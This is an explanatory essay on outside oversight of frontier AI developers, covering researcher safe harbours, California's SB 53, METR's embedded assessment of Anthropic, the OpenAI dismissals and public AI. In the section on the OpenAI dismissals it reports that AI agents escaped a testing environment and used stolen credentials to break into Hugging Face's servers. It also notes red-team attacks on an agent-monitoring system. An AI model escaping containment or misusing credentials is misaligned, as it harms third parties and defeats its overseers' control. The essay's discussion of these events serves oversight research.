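A law can let regulators, rather than companies, decide which outside researchers get access. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers who want to study the risks of very large online platforms, and the platforms must then give them data. The Act was written with social networks, online shops and search engines in mind, but a similar rule could cover frontier models.

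### Protection for uninvited testers

Most researchers who test a closed model are ordinary customers who have agreed to the developer's terms. Looking for ways around a safeguard may break those terms, and the company can respond by closing the account or threatening to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors asked companies to promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly.

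*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommended safe harbours of this kind and protection for whistleblowers. A safe harbour requires few resources, and nobody has to select the researchers. But it gives them no new access to the model, so they would still struggle to find rare or deliberately hidden behaviour.

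### Required disclosure

The same California report recommended that developers publish more about how they acquire data, keep models secure and test them before release. Three months later the governor signed SB 53, a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Anyone can read the published documents, and a company can't stop producing them just because it dislikes the attention. But the company writes them itself, and the law lets it remove trade secrets.

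Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much outsiders' knowledge can depend on wording. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

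### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw the private report during a longer investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In Casper's terms, METR had mostly outside-the-box access.

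Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. The team would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At those rates, a year's work would produce as much progress as once took

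- 12 × 1.1 ≈ 13 months on the lowest estimate
- 12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 months on the main estimate
- 12 × 2.9 ≈ 35 months on the highest

When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Anthropic's internal records let METR learn more than it could have from published scores. METR knew when each model, including those never released, had become available to most employees, so it could place them all on one timeline. It could also rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Publishing the weights of every released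 Claude model would not have given outsiders these records. Inside access is better than released weights for questions about how a company works, as opposed to how a finished model behaves.

### The redacted evidence

Readers of the assessment can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

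Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of what makes research faster would help other developers. But advocates of openness want to spread this kind of training expertise. Evaluators inside a lab can therefore improve oversight without making the expertise less concentrated.

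Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. This weakens the comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A supervisor can check a bank's accounts against established rules, but METR had to work out what the evidence meant, and its team did not fully agree.

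Some evidence suggests that METR is independent of Anthropic. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

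There are few organisations like METR. Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, it investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, and one of its employees worked with someone from Redwood Research to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses in three weeks. This work is useful, but if the same few specialists check every lab, any blind spots they have will affect every check.

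Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other partners, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Hugging Face may find it harder to look independent once it belongs to Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

### The OpenAI dismissals

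An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who will talk openly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job.

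In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts may overlap, because someone can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy was reasonable or the researchers broke it. Whichever account is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators. California's SB 53 might not reassure them, because it protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues about catastrophic risks, but doesn't list outside evaluators.

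### Making outside checks compulsory

Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. In September, Amodei (2026) committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.

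In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

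Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

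The objection is stronger against speed limits, which could help the leading company stay ahead, than against compulsory evaluators. At present Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. A law would take that power away from Anthropic as well as its competitors, and could also limit what companies may redact.

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. In September, leading companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before those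 standards exist. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

### Public AI

Audits and disclosure help people check models that someone else controls. Supporters of public AI want governments to pay for models, computing power and services that people can use directly. Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that open weights alone are "inert", because someone still has to supply the chips, adapt the model, build an interface and keep the service running. They note that research funding sometimes pays for training but rarely for running a model afterwards. Tan and Vincent belong to the Public AI Network, which promotes public AI.

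Tan and colleagues ask for public money at every stage, access for people outside the large companies, institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private firms. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an existing American service, runs open-weight models on shared machines, so a university group can get white-box access without buying the chips.

"Inert" is too strong a word for models that commercial hosts already sell cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that models available now may not stay available, since a host can close and a developer can stop releasing models. Their better evidence is that in May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, roughly 200 times as many as OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from a non-profit. Public funding might help non-profit models compete, though people may also have preferred Llama because it was better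 known or worked better.

Governments have tried several forms of public AI. India pays private labs to supply models and computing power, New York State shares a computing centre among its universities, and Sweden trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues also include China's close control of private companies. A government that pays for a model can influence its values as easily as a company can, so public ownership spreads control only if citizens can hold the government to account.

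One of the largest recent public models is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 high-end Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of the training computation is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

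That is a little over half the estimate for Inkling. A public consortium can therefore train at a scale similar to a well-funded start-up's, though the frontier labs can train at a much larger scale.

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million of public money to a five-year programme of fully open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, committed another $77 million. The combined sum would cover about one day of OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026.

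Tan and colleagues accept that public programmes, like other public projects, can be slow, struggle to hire, and serve whoever gains control of them, but point to GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as successes. A new government can also cut their funding. People could keep any weights already published, but they would lose the free computing power that made the weights useful to them.

### A say in what a model learns

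Downloading a free model doesn't give someone a say in how the next one is made. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed together, in some cases for centuries. Ostrom distinguished between a resource that anyone can take and a commons, where a defined group makes rules for using and maintaining it. One principle she found in lasting commons is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Applying this principle to AI would give members a say in which data a model learns from, how it should answer contested questions and who may use it.

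BLOOM, the multilingual model from 2022, is an early example. The BigScience project trained the 176-billion-weight model on a French public supercomputer. Its organisers began with a short list of widely spoken languages, then let any three or more participants fluent in another language add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed the text. Volunteers could therefore include a language that a company might have left out because it had few paying customers.

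BigScience also decided collectively that BLOOM's licence would restrict harmful uses, so the model doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A group that governs a model may want more restrictions on its use than a company that gives its model away.

The volunteers were mostly researchers, and many people affected by language models lack the time and training to join such a project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a less demanding way to take part. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine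 categories tested. The participants influenced a model's values without seeing its weights, but Anthropic designed the process and could decide whether to use the results.

BigScience's members had more control, but they depended on a grant of computing time for a single large training run. Garrido-Merchán lists a shortage of computing power among the main threats to a commons, along with free-riding, in which people use a shared model without contributing to its upkeep. BLOOM's weights are still available for anyone to fine-tune, but BigScience's members would need another grant to train a successor and decide together what it should learn.
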